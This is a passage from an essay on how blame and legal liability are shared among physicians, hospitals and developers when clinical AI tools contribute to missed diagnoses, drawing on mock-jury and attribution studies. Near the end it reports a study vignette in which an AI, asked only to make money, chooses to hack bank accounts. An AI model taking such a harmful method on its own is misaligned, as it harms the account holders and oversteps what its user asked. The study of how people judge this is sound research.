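Qi, Schölkopf and Jin could run their simulated doctor on every image to see which errors were avoidable. An oversight body can't do this with a real physician, and it rarely has a record of the physician's unaided judgement. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the complete causal model and all the background conditions of the case. The Shapley calculation requires miss rates for combinations of failings that may never have occurred at the hospital, and each additional failing doubles the number of combinations.

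Other inputs are value judgments that no log can settle, such as how much harm a saving in staff time excuses, how to weight the different causes, and what a careful physician should have known. An oversight body would have to choose these values and defend them. The formulas still help show where the parties disagree, because each party has to state the standard of conduct it is using.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

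Lawton and colleagues take the term "liability sink" from the heat sink, a component that draws heat away from a machine. They fear that clinicians will similarly absorb liability for an AI's recommendations, although they may not know what data the developer used or for which patients the tool is less accurate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, while a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Lawton and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before the impact.

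The law gives patients a practical reason to sue the clinician. In England, a negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence than a claim against the developer, which requires the patient to find and prove a defect in the software. The hospital usually pays as the employer, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can ask the developer to contribute, unless the developer's contract rules this out.

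Clinicians seem to expect this outcome. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), clinicians held simulated consultations with actors playing patients, and both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

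The opposing view is that the professional who makes the decision must stay answerable for it, because only that person meets the patient and can refuse the advice. This gives physicians a reason to check the software and patients somebody to turn to. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool."

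### An error in plain sight and a hidden one

Both positions depend on what the physician could have known. In one version of the chest-pain case, the letter about the earlier clot is in the chart, as in the Shapley example. The physician could have read it and refused the advice, and should answer for not reading it.

How much blame the physician deserves depends on how visible the letter was. If it was the first item in the chart, the physician clearly failed by overlooking it. If it was on page 200 of a scanned file, and the hospital allowed four minutes per patient, much of the fault lies with the people who set that pace. The developer also bears some blame, because its tool missed the same clot. If the physician alone is blamed, Lawton and colleagues' complaint is justified even in this version of the case.

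In the other version, the woman never had an earlier clot. A faulty software update has lowered the estimates for women her age, and nothing in her chart or examination contradicts the result, so reading the chart no longer helps. With the faulty tool, physicians miss 38% of clots if a senior physician reviews the case and 50% if not. The Shapley contributions become 39 points for the developer, 6 for the hospital and 0 for the physician.

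The liability-sink argument is much stronger here because the hospital bought the tool so that physicians would order fewer scans. Someone who wants physicians to stay answerable could reply that this one was still free to order the scan. But a duty to distrust every low estimate would make the tool pointless, and physicians couldn't follow a duty to distrust only the wrong estimates because they can't tell in advance which those are.

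Part of the dispute is about the word "answerable". In both versions the physician should explain to the family what happened, since nobody else was in the room. The physician deserves blame only in the version with the letter. Separating explanation from blame would give each side most of what it wants, but someone would still need to compensate the family in the hidden-error version. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and developers to pay into a shared insurance scheme, which could compensate the family without a finding that the physician was at fault.

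They also favour tools that show predictions instead of recommending an action, because clinicians then make the decision in a more traditional way. This may help, but the chest-pain tool only predicts a risk, and a wrong prediction can mislead a physician just as a wrong recommendation can.

### Mock juries and the cost of disagreeing with AI

The case for holding physicians answerable relies heavily on their power to refuse advice. Experiments suggest that refusing can be risky for them. Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI:

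| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. Adding an AI that correctly found the bleed raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by almost 20 percentage points, although the AI misled no one. Participants may have had a good reason, because dismissing a correct warning can be a sign of carelessness. But jurors see only the correct warning, and a tool that gives many false alarms also gives radiologists good reason to dismiss some of its warnings.

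The radiologist's routine also affects how people judge liability. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up with 282 participants and the same brain bleed, which the AI had flagged in both versions. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the warning. Reading every scan twice takes time, but it creates a record of the radiologist's unaided judgement, which would help investigators.

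The follow-up did not test cases in which the AI misses the abnormality, and AJMC (2026) reports that the effect of a second reading in those cases is unknown. The chest-pain physician is in a similar position because the tool missed the clot.

These results come from lay people who read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that earlier American experiments also found lay jurors harsher on physicians who reject AI advice, but that in some countries court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability.

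### Blame for hospitals

A hospital may attract more blame if it uses AI. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked about 300 people, nearly all British, to judge a hospital after a patient was harmed. Average ratings of the hospital's responsibility were 4.67 when a physician had worked alone, 5.10 when a physician had worked with AI, and 5.80 when AI had worked alone. Their stated likelihood of taking legal action rose in the same order, from 4.23 to 4.82 to 5.46.

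A second study, with about 600 people, compared three ways of combining physicians and AI, which the researchers call autonomous, sequential and interactive:

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 4.64 |
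| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |

When the physician and the AI worked interactively, participants held the hospital about as responsible as when the physician worked alone. In the other two forms of collaboration, their ratings were close to those for AI alone. Involving a physician therefore did little to protect the hospital's reputation unless the physician worked interactively with the AI.

Choi and colleagues asked about the hospital, while Bernstein and colleagues asked about the radiologist, so their results don't conflict. The same AI system could increase the blame on a hospital and reduce the blame on a physician who agreed with it.

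### Blame for people who follow advice

Following bad advice partly excuses a decision-maker, and it seems to matter little whether the advice comes from a person or a machine. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points of their own to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

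Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish people who had chosen selfishly without advice. The average fell to 4.34 when advice had encouraged the selfish choice, and rose to 6.12 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. After selfish advice, the average was 4.35 when the adviser was human and 4.33 when it was an AI. Participants attributed slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI, as described earlier, but this did not affect how much they spent on punishment.

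The result fits the mock-jury finding that people are harsher on those who reject good advice. It may not carry over to medicine, though, because the decision-makers knew they were taking money from a charity, whereas a physician who trusts a wrong estimate is trying to help the patient. The participants also had no way to punish the adviser.

In five online experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read about thefts from hacked bank accounts and rate from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the outcome. The third experiment comes closest to advisory AI, because an AI gives an instruction and a person carries it out. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, the average causality ratings were about 83 for the person and 57 for the AI. When the AI only told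 the person to make money, and the person chose the method, the averages were about 92 for the person and 27 for the AI.

People did not always treat the human as the main cause. When a person asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, people gave the AI the higher rating, about 80 to 51. The difference here depended on who had chosen the harmful method. These results suggest that a physician who makes the final decision will receive most of the blame, though nobody in the experiments was misled by false information.

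The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from its own tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the company's causality at about 78, although it was far removed from the theft. Adding the company lowered the ratings of the human user but left those of the AI largely unchanged. If the same thing happened in court, a physician would benefit from having the developer as a fellow defendant.

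### Why blame is not evidence of causation

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the theft would have been without each party, which is close to the but-for test. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, participants judged the theft about equally likely without the person as without the AI, but they rated the person as much more of a cause. Their causality ratings evidently reflected something besides what would have happened otherwise, such as who acted freely or who broke a rule.

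The mock juries show the same thing. The share of participants who found a breach fell by about 22 percentage points when the scan was read a second time, although the missed bleed and the brain damage were the same. Telling participants about the AI's error rate also changed their verdicts, but an error rate can't show whether the AI's output influenced this radiologist. These details may be relevant to fault, but they don't change how the injury happened.

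The participants also had no evidence about causation to weigh, because the researchers told them what had happened. Their answers show how people react to that story. If 800 of 1,000 people who read the chest-pain case blame the physician, that does not help investigators determine whether the physician opened the estimate or would have ordered a scan without it.

Such judgements are still useful for predicting a verdict or deciding whether to settle a lawsuit. They can also affect how physicians act. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, warns in Penn State Health News that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the consequences of being wrong are too serious, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. A physician with the same fear could follow a false low-risk estimate against their own judgement, and the expectation of blame would then be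 one cause of a missed clot.
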